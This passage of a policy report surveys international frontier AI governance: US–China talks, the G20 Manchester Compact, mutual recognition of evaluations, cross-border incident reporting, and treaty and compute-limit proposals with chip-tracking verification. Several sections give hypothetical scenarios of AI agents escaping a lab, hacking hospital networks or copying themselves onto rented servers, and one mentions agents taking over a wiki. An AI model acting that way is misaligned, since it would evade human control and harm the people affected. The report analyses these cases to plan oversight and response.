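The ministers also favoured risk-based rules for particular sectors over broad new requirements. For frontier models, this has the same weakness as Britain's approach, because no sector's regulator is responsible for the model itself.

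The United States is not alone in emphasizing sovereignty. The G20's *Chair's Statement* (2025), issued under South Africa's presidency, acknowledged the need for global cooperation but also affirmed each jurisdiction's right to act for itself. Britain, which takes over the G20 in 2027 and wants countries to agree on the Manchester Compact, will have to work with members who have just endorsed this language.

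### Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

Washington prefers partnerships like Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of semiconductors, AI infrastructure and rare earths among friendly countries. Ten partners, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands, joined at its second summit in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. Britain is also a member. The State Department then offered between $1 million and $50 million for each of three projects to build a system that would track shipments and speed them through customs, starting with a trial in Panama.

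The declaration is non-binding and sets no safety standards for models. It could matter indirectly, because whoever controls the supply of advanced chips has some influence over who can train a frontier model. But the summit took place on 25 and 26 June, while Commerce's export controls still kept foreign customers from using Anthropic's newest models, which showed partners that they could not count on access. Many signatories now want reassurance about this, according to participants in an expert discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised.

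China's answer is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026 in Shanghai, its provisional headquarters. President Xi Jinping said there that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country", and promised that the organisation would help align rules and technical standards (Capelouto, 2026, *Token diplomacy*).

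China presents itself as the partner of countries that the United States leaves out. It supports a central role for the UN and complains about American export controls, which it calls "high fences around a small yard". This position is generous, but it also serves China's interests. Rules made by consensus would reduce American influence, and countries that build on Chinese models may later buy Chinese cloud services and chips. A State Department spokesperson told Capelouto that such partnerships end in dependency on Chinese infrastructure.

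The governments that China and the United States are trying to influence are less easily led than either side implies. Chinese firms built Tanzania's national fibre network with Chinese state loans, but the official in charge of the country's AI plans is developing a national system on which start-ups can use either Chinese or American models. Cameroon is testing a small model for civil servants on IBM equipment.

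So far the organisation has made few clear commitments. Participants in the discussion noted that it had no Western members and few African ones, and called it more of an optics exercise. They thought China had built more capacity abroad by releasing open models than through diplomacy. For frontier safety, access and caution conflict most over open models, because the same openness that lets a ministry in Zambia adapt a free model to its own needs also lets anyone remove the model's safeguards.

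### China's rules at home

China regulates AI more tightly at home than its offer abroad might suggest. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the public in China have had to follow national rules on training data and content. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must also carry out a security assessment and register its algorithms with the authorities. In practice, a company needs official clearance before it launches a public chatbot, and no Western government has an equivalent requirement.

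The assessments mostly cover content, including political content, not whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. The rules also do not apply to models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China, so a laboratory could use a powerful model internally without going through this process.

Work on severe risks has developed separately, mainly through guidance. In September 2025 a national standards committee published the second version of its voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework, which covers loss of control and the misuse of AI to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Two months earlier, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, had published a voluntary framework for frontier developers. It separates "yellow lines", which are early warnings, from "red lines" that a model should not cross.

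Participants in the discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues said that the International AI Safety Report's categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk now appear in Chinese AI law. They disagreed about whether officials would take catastrophic risk seriously before seeing evidence of human-level AI. Some thought that recent American models, and the US government's reaction to them, had already begun to change minds in Beijing. Chinese companies are also becoming less uniformly open. Some now release models in stages, though participants attributed this to commercial pressure.

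### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China held one official meeting on AI under President Biden, in 2024. Ryan Hass, a former White House official, calls it "shambolic" in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), because the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda and the outcome. His colleague David Edelman, who has taken part in unofficial talks with Chinese experts for seven years, says both countries worry about terrorists and criminals using AI for hacking or biological weapons, but he doubts the two presidents could discuss something as sensitive as biology.

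Trump and Xi agreed to resume official talks at their Beijing summit in May 2026. On 20 September Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal excluded export controls on chips. China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue as part of trade talks that month, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). By 26 September the two countries had agreed to set up the alert channel and meet again in November.

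According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent's plan for the November dialogue included sharing methods for testing models. That would go further than anything the two governments agreed at Bletchley, where China did not join the testing statement. It is unclear whether the dialogue took place as planned.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), includes Xi's general call for human control of AI but no military agreement. The two accounts are compatible, but it is hard to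 hold China to a promise that only the US has described, and Bessent sometimes limited it to "major" military operations.

The alert channel is, in principle, more useful. Suppose AI agents escape from a Chinese laboratory and break into an American hospital's network. A quick warning from Beijing could stop Washington from mistaking the accident for a Chinese state attack. But Beijing would have to admit that a laboratory had lost control of its agents and reveal something about what its model can do. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not say who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Without an agreed threshold, each government can decide that its own accident is not serious enough to report.

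The United States and China are at least still talking despite their rivalry. Their leaders met in Shenzhen three days after the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, and they are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Many forums, few duties

Having many forums can help if each does a different job. The OECD can collect company reports while the UN gives small countries a hearing, and the United States and China can warn each other of accidents without waiting for 191 other governments. Chatham House argues that small coalitions prevent gridlock, and that common technical methods could spare companies from repeating the same tests for each country. Work in the other forums can also continue if one fails.

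None of the forums has agreed which capabilities make a frontier model too dangerous to release, a task ministers set themselves in Seoul. No forum can inspect a model or delay its launch, and adding members or meetings does not change this, because every forum has left those powers with national governments, most of which have not given them to anyone.

Governments pick the forums that suit them. The United States missed the launch of the UN dialogue and sent a White House adviser to Geneva, while it hosted the G20 ministers and built Pax Silica. China praises the UN and has started an organisation of its own. But governments can't be avoiding a strict forum for frontier AI, because none exists. A country that stays out of the Council of Europe's convention avoids duties on human rights, but the convention would not have required it to test its most capable models.

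The harm may come later, if a forum proposes real duties. A reluctant government could then cite the G20's language on sovereignty, or its own membership of a friendlier group, as evidence that it is already cooperating. Small countries also have few diplomats to send to so many meetings, which gives the countries that can attend them all more say over the result.

Among these forums, only the UN and the G20 include both the United States and China, and neither is likely to produce rules that bind them. Participants in the July discussion doubted that the UN could achieve much unless the two countries first cooperated on something specific, such as how to respond when someone misuses an open-weight model. A US-China agreement would cover most frontier development, but the countries that asked in Geneva for a say would have no part in writing it.

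## Proposals for common standards, incident reporting and mutual recognition

Several proposals for closing the gaps between national rules would leave lawmaking with each country. Governments would agree on good practice, accept each other's test results, warn each other about accidents and plan their responses. The proposal with the most political effort behind it is the Manchester Compact, which Andy Burnham wants the G20 to agree in November 2027.

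### The Manchester Compact

In September 2026 Burnham told the UN General Assembly that he wanted "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI (Hits Radio, *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*). On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office set out four "guardrails", which are still very general.

| Guardrail | What the standards would have to settle |
|---|---|
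| AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in | How fast a developer must be able to stop a model, including one it uses only internally |
| Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents | Which incidents count, who hears about them and how soon |
| Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks | Who picks and pays the experts, and what access they get |
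| AI serves the public, and bad actors cannot get hold of it | Which capabilities to withhold, and whether that rules out some open-weight models |

The first guardrail is the hardest to turn into a standard. AISI's directors know of no reliable way to make a model do what its developers intend, so no government could certify that a company had done so. A workable standard would instead have to cover the precautions a company takes, such as monitoring its agents and practising how to shut them down.

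AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December. That leaves a little over eleven months to negotiate before the Manchester summit, which is on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026). Britain's first task will be to get consensus on the technical standards, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a POLITICO analysis. Starting with standards seems right, because officials can agree on what counts as an incident without agreeing on whether to regulate. Burnham has also offered AISI's expertise to other countries, which gives governments without a testing institute a reason to take part early.

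### Will Washington and Beijing agree?

Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain can lead on guardrails against loss of control but needs the support of the United States and China. POLITICO's analysis, as reported by enikos.gr, identifies disagreements within the British government and warnings from technology companies as further obstacles.

Hours before Burnham's UN speech, Trump told the same assembly that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence". He has also called existential warnings about AI a "HOAX", although Burnham points out that Trump has acknowledged some risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). Before the September ministerial, a White House official said that Washington would press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to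 build anything*). The Compact could avoid that objection by leaving the checks to existing national bodies.

The American position may be less settled than it looks. Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026) described tensions between the Commerce Department and the White House technology office, but neither side necessarily wants Burnham's guardrails. Xi has repeatedly called for human control of AI, so China could probably sign the first guardrail. Beijing would find it much harder to accept outside checks on Chinese laboratories and openness about their accidents.

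The G20's record can also be read more hopefully. *The G20's quiet rebuttal to the AI arms race* (Turobov, 2025) finds nine years of consistently cooperative texts on AI, which kept the subject away from great-power rivalry by treating it sector by sector. The Compact, however, is about the most capable models themselves, where that rivalry is strongest. Britain could also go ahead without the United States. The G20 leaders' 2025 Johannesburg declaration covered AI, and the United States was not part of it, according to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*. But that declaration was mainly about development, and a frontier safety agreement without the United States would lack the government with the most influence over leading developers.

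### Why 2008 may be a poor guide

Burnham's model is Gordon Brown, who hosted the G20 in London in April 2009 after the financial crisis. Leaders there created the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial rules without a treaty or the power to fine banks. At the G7 in June, Sam Altman proposed an international forum for testing standards, and Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, who once chaired the board, likened the idea to it, according to a summary on the news aggregator Ground News, *CEOs of Anthropic and Google DeepMind Call for U.S.-Led AI Coalition*.

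The board is a good model for an institution, but it was founded under different political conditions. By 2009 the financial crisis had already happened, and governments had spent huge sums rescuing banks. The United States was at the centre of the crisis and wanted a joint response, and President Bush had convened the first G20 leaders' summit. The worst harms from AI are still forecasts, and the American president objects to the remedy.

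Finance also had regulators who could turn an international standard into national rules. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, had published its first capital standard in 1988, and its members could impose tougher ones on the banks they supervised. Britain has no comparable regulator for frontier models. Even with all these advantages, the main post-crisis capital rules were agreed in 2010 and not fully phased in until 2019, a period more than twice as long as ChatGPT has existed.

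### One evaluation for several regulators

Under a mutual recognition agreement, each country accepts the other's tests or certificates as its own. Suppose AISI tests an American company's new model for biological and cyber capabilities, and the AI Office in Brussels needs evidence about the same capabilities. If the Office accepted AISI's evaluation, the company would not have to arrange a second one.

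The two bodies would first have to agree on test methods. They would need to specify which version of the model the testers get, whether its safeguards are on, what tools it can use, how many attempts it gets and how long the testers spend improving its tools. AISI's experiment with better tools showed how much the time spent on improving them matters, so a foreign regulator can learn little from a result without these details. The international network's joint tests are useful preparation for this.

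Regulators would also have to agree on which evaluators to trust. An evaluator has a reason to be lenient if a developer provides most of its income or can replace it after a bad result. The EU's Code lets the company choose its evaluator. Regulators could instead keep a joint list, assign evaluators from it and audit their work. American and European drug regulators spent years assessing each other's inspectors before they relied on each other's factory inspections.

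Confidentiality may be the most difficult part. A report with enough detail for a foreign regulator to rely on could also reveal how to break the model's safeguards. Governments could share the methods and main results widely and restrict the dangerous details to a few cleared officials. But the United States could block an agreement if its unpublished review framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

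Once these terms are in place, the company sends one evaluation to every regulator, and each applies its own law to the result. An OECD system has worked this way for chemicals since 1981. Countries accept safety data from each other's laboratories if the laboratories follow agreed methods, but each still decides whether to allow the chemical. Governments should probably start with this modest version of mutual recognition for frontier AI, because they can use the same measurement even if they disagree about how much risk to accept.

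Mutual recognition would save companies little at first, because few governments require an evaluation. Britain requires none, so it has nothing to waive in return if the EU accepts AISI's work. A better reason for mutual recognition is the shortage of testers. The AI Office's safety unit is too small to duplicate something like AISI's hardest cyber range.

A single evaluation leaves only one chance to notice a problem. If an evaluator misses a dangerous capability one time in five, two independent evaluators will both miss it only one time in 25. Under mutual recognition, every country would rely on the same evaluation, so the chance of missing the capability would return to one in five, for all of them at once. This happened in aviation, where foreign regulators relied heavily on the American certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, and the American regulator had delegated much of that work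 to Boeing. After two crashes killed 346 people, the European regulator did its own review before letting the aircraft fly again. An AI agreement should let any regulator repeat a test it doubts, and should require a new evaluation after a major change to the model.

### Warning other countries about an incident

Suppose AI agents escape from a test in California and break into hospital networks in France and Japan. A cross-border reporting system would work roughly like this:

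1. The developer's monitoring, or a hospital's, detects the intrusion.
2. The developer reports it to its own government. Existing deadlines range from 24 hours to 15 days.
3. Officials decide whether other countries need to know, using criteria agreed in advance.
4. A contact point that is open day and night tells its foreign counterparts which model is involved, what it is doing and how to block it.
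5. Any government that hears of an incident elsewhere can ask about it and get an answer by a deadline.
6. Investigators share the cause, so that other developers can look for the same flaw.

Frontier AI has some rules for the second step and almost nothing after it. Public health has all six. The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, give a government 48 hours to assess an urgent event. It must then notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours if the answer to at least two of four questions is yes:

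- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread abroad?
- Is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions?

Mengesha values these rules because they require governments to pass on a warning even while they are uncertain. An AI version could keep the first three questions and ask, as the fourth, whether other developers' models might have the same flaw. These questions would have covered the takeover of a German-language wiki by OpenAI's agents, which the EU Code's deadlines arguably did not cover. The agents' behaviour was unexpected and affected a website used in other countries, so two of the answers would have been yes, enough to require the US government to warn other governments.

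The health rules have also failed in ways that an AI incident-reporting system could repeat. WHO first learned of the outbreak in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 from a notice on a city website rather than a formal notification. It asked China for details the next day and got them two days later, although the regulations call for a first reply within 24 hours. WHO could not punish the delay. In November 2021 South Africa reported the Omicron variant promptly, and other countries responded with travel bans. A government that expects its AI companies to lose foreign customers after a report will be tempted to wait. Participants could promise not to restrict a model merely because its home country reported a problem. The health regulations similarly discourage unnecessary travel bans, but they did not prevent the Omicron bans.

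Nuclear safety has a common scale for rating events, the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale. It runs from 0 to 7, and each level is about ten times as severe as the one below, so ministers in different countries can understand a rating without arguing about what "serious" means. But each country rates its own accidents, often before it has the facts. Japan provisionally rated Fukushima a 4 in March 2011 and raised it to 7 a month later. An AI alert should therefore go out before anyone assigns a severity rating, and preferably someone other than the developer's home government would assign the final one. Agreeing on the levels would also be harder for AI, which has no single measure comparable to the amount of radiation released, though the OECD's incident categories are a starting point.

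AI incidents are also easier to hide than nuclear accidents. The Soviet Union had still not announced the Chernobyl accident two days later, when workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation. The only evidence of an AI accident may be on the developer's servers. Other governments would have to rely partly on victims and whistleblowers to learn of it, so any government should be able to start the process with evidence from its own territory.

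The alert channel that the United States and China have agreed on could become the first part of such a system, once they decide when to use it.

### Filing response plans before a crisis

A warning helps only if the people who receive it know what to do. Companies' safety frameworks cover disaster prevention at length but include little on how developers, cloud providers and governments would act together if prevention failed. Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry to fill this gap.

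An independent panel with rotating members would write a set of scenarios. Developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would then each file an "if-then" plan with a public authority. A plan would specify what would trigger action, what the organisation would do and what resources it had set aside. The authority would compare the plans to find gaps and conflicts, and update the scenarios after drills and real incidents. The scenarios could be public, but access to the plans might have to be restricted.

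In a hypothetical scenario, a model copies itself onto rented servers in three countries. The developer plans to have the cloud provider close the accounts within an hour. The provider plans to wait for an official request, but the agency that would send it has nobody on duty at weekends. Each plan looks reasonable alone, but together they would leave the model running from Friday night until Monday. A registry could reveal this mistake and would require only some paperwork.

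Mengesha suggests discouraging empty promises by rewarding companies that have good plans with government contracts, public computing power or lighter regulation. A company could also post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act when its own trigger was met. The bond is the more convincing idea, though someone would have to rule on whether the trigger had been met, and companies would write vague triggers to avoid losing money. Lighter regulation is a risky reward because a company could write an excellent plan and have nobody capable of carrying it out, so it would be better to base any reward on drills than on documents.

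Mengesha thinks transparency may improve coordination a good deal even without legal commitments. That is plausible for a cloud provider and a developer who both want to stop a runaway model, but less so for rival governments, which may not want to reveal how they would respond to an attack. An international registry might have to begin with accidents and terrorism, where these governments' interests overlap most.

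Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) applies similar thinking to diplomacy, recommending that governments draft "off-the-shelf" agreements and settle red lines now, so that the agreements can be used quickly if a crisis makes them politically possible. The response to Chernobyl is an encouraging precedent. The International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on reporting cross-border releases in 1985, and governments adopted a convention on early notification within five months of the accident. Text drafted for the Manchester Compact could be useful in the same way even if the G20 rejects it in 2027.

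### What middle powers could offer or withhold

Middle powers are countries with large economies or useful expertise but few or no frontier AI developers. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reports that they increasingly see a need to work together, and argues that Britain should help. They could start work on incident reporting without the United States or China, since many of the victims of an AI accident would be in their countries.

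They also have things that developers want. Britain can offer AISI's testing. The EU, Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia together have more than 750 million mostly well-off people, over twice the population of the United States. A few countries supply equipment and components that frontier training depends on. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, and South Korean companies make most of the specialised memory for AI chips.

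Withholding any of these would harm the coalition itself. A ban on chip equipment would hurt Dutch and Korean companies and invite American retaliation. Shutting out a leading model would cut off the coalition's own hospitals and businesses, as the US export controls did in June. Narrower threats are more believable. Members could refuse government contracts to a developer that hides incidents, or delay its next launch where their laws allow. Members would have to act together, though, because a developer could offer one of them early access in return for leniency. Sharing test results within the coalition would make such an offer less tempting.

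The alternative is a US-led coalition. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for one at the G7 in June, and Canada was in favour, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. It would include the government with the most power over the leading companies. But that government had cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models five days before the executives made their case. Middle powers would be wise to ask for guaranteed access, or at least notice of a cutoff, before joining.

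### Do voluntary standards bind only the willing?

The obvious objection to all these schemes is that the developers who matter most, the careless ones, can ignore them. Voluntary standards alone cannot prevent this, but they can become harder to ignore when buyers, insurers or regulators make compliance a condition of something a company needs.

The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989, issues recommendations for preventing money laundering. They are not a treaty, but the task force also publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks elsewhere treat business from those countries with more suspicion. Governments often change their laws to get off them. A similar list of AI developers that conceal incidents or refuse independent tests could influence customers in many countries.

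Governments could start by applying the Compact's standards to the models they buy. A health service, for example, could require any company that sells it a model to meet them. Like the American rule on synthetic DNA, though, this requirement would not bind anyone who can do without public money.

Insurers could charge careful developers less, or refuse to cover developers that haven't had an independent evaluation. This should work best for frequent, moderate losses, such as when an agent deletes a customer's files. Insurers have no loss history from which to price a catastrophe, and the damage could exceed what they could pay. They may exclude catastrophes from their policies, in which case premiums would give developers no incentive to prevent them.

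Market access is the strongest condition, but imposing it requires a law. If the EU and Britain allowed the sale of a frontier model only when its developer met the standards, the standards would no longer be voluntary for developers that wanted customers there. The condition would have to apply to the whole company. Otherwise, a developer could meet the standards for its public models and ignore them for the internal models that worry AISI most. Even then, the condition would have little influence over a Chinese laboratory with enough customers at home, or over one that gives its models away.

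## Proposals for treaties, inspection and an international agency

The stronger proposals work through trade, chips or direct limits on what developers may build, because a Chinese laboratory that can do without foreign customers would find it harder to do without advanced chips, and its government might accept limits on training if American companies faced the same ones. Governments have not adopted any of these proposals. Several borrow from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) or CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

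| Design | Who takes part | What triggers action | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification of countries | Any state, perhaps starting with a few | A state's AI rules fall below a minimum standard | An international body checks states, and national regulators check companies | Other members restrict trade in AI and chips |
| Agency like the IAEA | States with frontier developers, then others | A state breaks agreed safeguards | The agency, through audits and data-centre inspections | None of its own |
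| Chip bargain like the NPT | Countries that export or import advanced chips | An importer has no certified rules | Auditors with a registry of chips | No more advanced chips |
| Joint laboratory like CERN | The United States, its allies and companies | Someone plans a frontier training run | The project's own security staff | Exclusion from the project and its chips |
| Red lines | As many states as possible | A model has a banned ability, or someone puts it to a banned use | Depends on the treaty | Depends on the treaty |
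| Limit on training | The United States and China, then everyone else | Training above a compute limit, or banned research | Inspectors and national intelligence agencies | Sanctions, with disruption of the project as a last resort |

### Certifying countries

The design closest to ordinary regulation came from *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), published a few months before the Bletchley summit. The paper proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies, checking whether each country's laws met agreed minimum standards for frontier AI and whether the country enforced them. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from an uncertified country, and could also stop selling specialised chips to that country.

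A country might have to impose these bans to keep its own certificate. Sanctions are usually weakened because each government hopes that others will bear the cost. This requirement would help because a member that was lenient with an outsider would risk its own trade.

Trager and colleagues argue that regulating country by country leaves some places with weak rules, and that aviation and shipping already have international bodies that set common standards. Under their plan for a similar body for AI, national regulators would deal with the companies, so governments would have less reason to fear that foreign inspectors were seeking their laboratories' secrets. Countries without enough experts could ask the international body to monitor companies for them. The plan leaves out military AI, where they expected slower progress.

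The import ban would be hard to apply. A customs officer cannot tell by looking at a car whether engineers designed its brakes with an uncertified model, so members would have to rely on companies' declarations. An organization with strict standards would also have to refuse the United States a certificate, because the country has no federal law requiring developers to test frontier models. Members would then have to exclude most of the leading models from their own economies. Certification looks better suited to spreading rules that the United States and China already have than to persuading either to adopt new ones.

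### The nuclear models

The IAEA, founded in 1957, inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that countries are not diverting material to weapons. Under the NPT, in force since 1970, most countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five recognised nuclear powers to pursue disarmament.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes AI counterparts to the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An International AI Agency would monitor safeguards and spread the benefits of AI. It would grow out of the existing network of testing institutes, which would begin with joint evaluations, then agree on safeguards through the summits, and only later try out inspections of data centres. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, a country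 could import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI.

Under this bargain, those who accept inspection receive chips in return. Belfield argues that governments want to know that nobody is carrying out a secret or unsafe training run, and that American export controls already provide some initial leverage.

The nuclear record shows how such a bargain can fail. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The IAEA cannot punish violations itself, so it refers them to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have vetoes. An AI agency that relied on the council could not act against either of the countries that matter most. Withholding chips would put pressure on China without a vote, but it is hard to see who would withhold them from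 the United States, whose companies design most of them.

### A joint laboratory

Twelve European countries founded CERN in 1954 to share machines that few of them could afford alone. People use the phrase "CERN for AI" for quite different projects. In an essay in Krasodomski, Gwagwa and colleagues (2024), *Artificial intelligence and the challenge for global governance*, Elliot Jones considers what such an organisation might address. A centre for safety research could include Chinese scientists and publish most of its work, both of which would be hard for a laboratory that trained frontier models.

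Belfield describes a laboratory of the latter kind, run by the United States, allied governments and companies. It would start with a pilot project, expand if that went well, and eventually absorb its members' other frontier projects. Agreements with adversaries would come last. Belfield thinks a joint project would be safer and more legitimate than one run by a technology company or a single state, and that few others could pay for frontier training. If 2024 trends continue, the largest training run in 2030 could take 2 × 10²⁹ operations and tens of millions of chips.

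The cost argument has weakened since then. Jared Kaplan has disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took under 10²⁶ operations to train, which suggests that a developer outside the joint project might not need anything so large. CERN is also an odd model for a secret laboratory, because its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. Publishing a frontier model's parameters would let any government or criminal copy it. If the laboratory kept them secret, the Chinese government might well see the project as an American attempt to win the race, and speed up its own work in response.

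### Red lines

A red line is a ban on a particular AI ability or use, such as a model's ability to copy itself across the internet without permission. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, an open letter launched at the UN in September 2025, asked governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. With a few weeks left, governments have not done so.

Red lines appeal to diplomats because rivals can accept them while disagreeing about most other things. Violations are hard to detect, since capability tests are run after training and can miss capabilities. Bans on uses can be even harder to check. In November 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither country can inspect the other's command systems to confirm it.

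### A treaty to limit training

A compute limit avoids part of this difficulty, because it applies before anyone knows what the model can do. The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that has long warned that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set these limits:

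- **Above 10²⁴ FLOP:** nobody may train a model.
- **Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP:** the developer needs approval, and officials monitor the training.
- **Below 10²² FLOP:** no approval or monitoring.

The treaty's upper limit on training compute is a tenth of the EU's threshold. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much compute as the treaty would allow. People could keep using existing models, but anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

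An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Sixteen of them running at half speed would need about four years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴ operations, so a small hidden cluster could not easily exceed it. The same sixteen chips could reach 10²² operations in about two weeks.

The United States and China would form the treaty's first executive council, and other members could be added later. The coalition could use export controls, sanctions and visa bans against a country that refused to comply, and could disrupt a dangerous project if these measures failed.

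Scher and colleagues argue that developers are not on course to work out how to control superintelligent AI before they build it, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable. They want a global halt because a partial one would not last. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States stopped alone, and that the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up if only the United States and China stopped.

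They acknowledge that the world would give up useful AI, the United States would lose its lead, companies and financial markets would suffer, and inspections might leak secrets. They also acknowledge that the political will does not exist. A reader who thinks extinction very unlikely will find the drawbacks far too great.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a milder, conditional treaty. The network of testing institutes would oversee audits of models above a compute threshold and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. Neither AISI nor any of its counterparts has that power in its own country.

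### How inspectors would check

If the United States and China agreed that neither would allow a training run above 10²⁶ operations without telling the other, each would first declare its large data centres, with their locations, power supplies and numbers of chips. The other would check the list against satellite images and whatever it could learn about electricity use.

This works for the biggest sites. Belfield estimates that the largest training run of 2030 will need 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses. But a run of 10²⁶ operations spread over six months needs only about 16,000 H100s working at 40% of full speed. With cooling, they would draw roughly 20 megawatts, which is ordinary for a commercial data centre. Satellites could show the building but not what its computers were doing.

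#### Tracking the chips

The governments would therefore need to know where the chips are. Belfield proposes giving each advanced chip a unique identity, recording every change of owner and auditing chips at random. Suppose China has declared 1.6 million chips and secretly moved 1% of them, enough for the hidden run. If auditors ask to see 300 chips chosen at random, the chance that they pick at least one missing chip is

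**1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%**

If China has moved only 0.1% of its chips, the same audit has a 26% chance of detecting this, and auditors would need to check about 3,000 chips to raise the chance back to 95%. These odds also apply only if the registry was complete, since smuggled chips and chips that a government never declared would not be in the sample. Scher and colleagues would look for those chips by combining sales records, compulsory reporting, monitoring of power consumption and surprise inspections.

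The United States controls exports of advanced chips, so some records exist, but there is no international registry. The American requirement to report large computing clusters ended when President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order.

#### Checking what they are running

Declared chips could still be used for forbidden work. Belfield describes one method of checking, in which an auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip busy with an undeclared training run will not answer in time, so the auditor learns whether the chip is in use without seeing the computation. Scher and colleagues want tamper-resistant devices that can distinguish training from ordinary use. Under their proposal, inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips until such devices exist.

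Most methods of verifying compliance with an AI treaty are still being researched. Mauricio Baker of RAND, an American research institute, and four colleagues concluded in 2025 that governments could eventually use six largely independent methods, from security features built into chips to whistleblower programmes. But they found that developers had yet to build or properly test many of the technologies. Training may also be getting harder to distinguish from ordinary use, because a model in reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating answers, much as it does when serving customers.

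#### People and intelligence

Inspectors on site can talk to engineers and check usage reports against what they see. The closest existing arrangement is the embedded evaluator. Anthropic has given staff from METR employee-like access, and its chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls this step the key to verifying any promise to slow down. He compares such evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. But METR is a private American group at an American company, so its access does not show that a company would accept a Chinese official on the same terms.

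Insiders and spies may notice activity that inspectors miss. In 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, which Iran had not declared to the IAEA. A large training run needs many engineers, any of whom could disclose it. California and the EU already offer some protection or a confidential channel to people who report AI dangers, but a Chinese engineer who informed a foreign government would risk a long prison sentence or worse. Partly for this reason, a treaty that relied on whistleblowers would constrain the United States more than China.

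Inspectors would also need to find violations quickly. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of weapons-ready material within about a month, because a country could make a bomb soon afterwards. In the example above, inspectors would have six months before the hidden run produced a model file. At two bytes per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Hidden uranium can still be removed if it is found late, but a model may already have been copied, and inspectors could never be sure that they had every copy.

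### Is compute like uranium?

Belfield argues for controlling chips, in response to the objection that nuclear models don't fit because uranium, unlike AI, is scarce, measurable and impossible to send electronically. Chips, on this argument, are in some ways a better target than uranium. Each of the goods on the main nuclear export control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three.

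That is a good answer for new training runs, but it does nothing about open-weight models that people have already downloaded, and it depends on large amounts of compute remaining necessary. Belfield accepts that big improvements in algorithms, or in training across scattered sites, would make the approach much less attractive.

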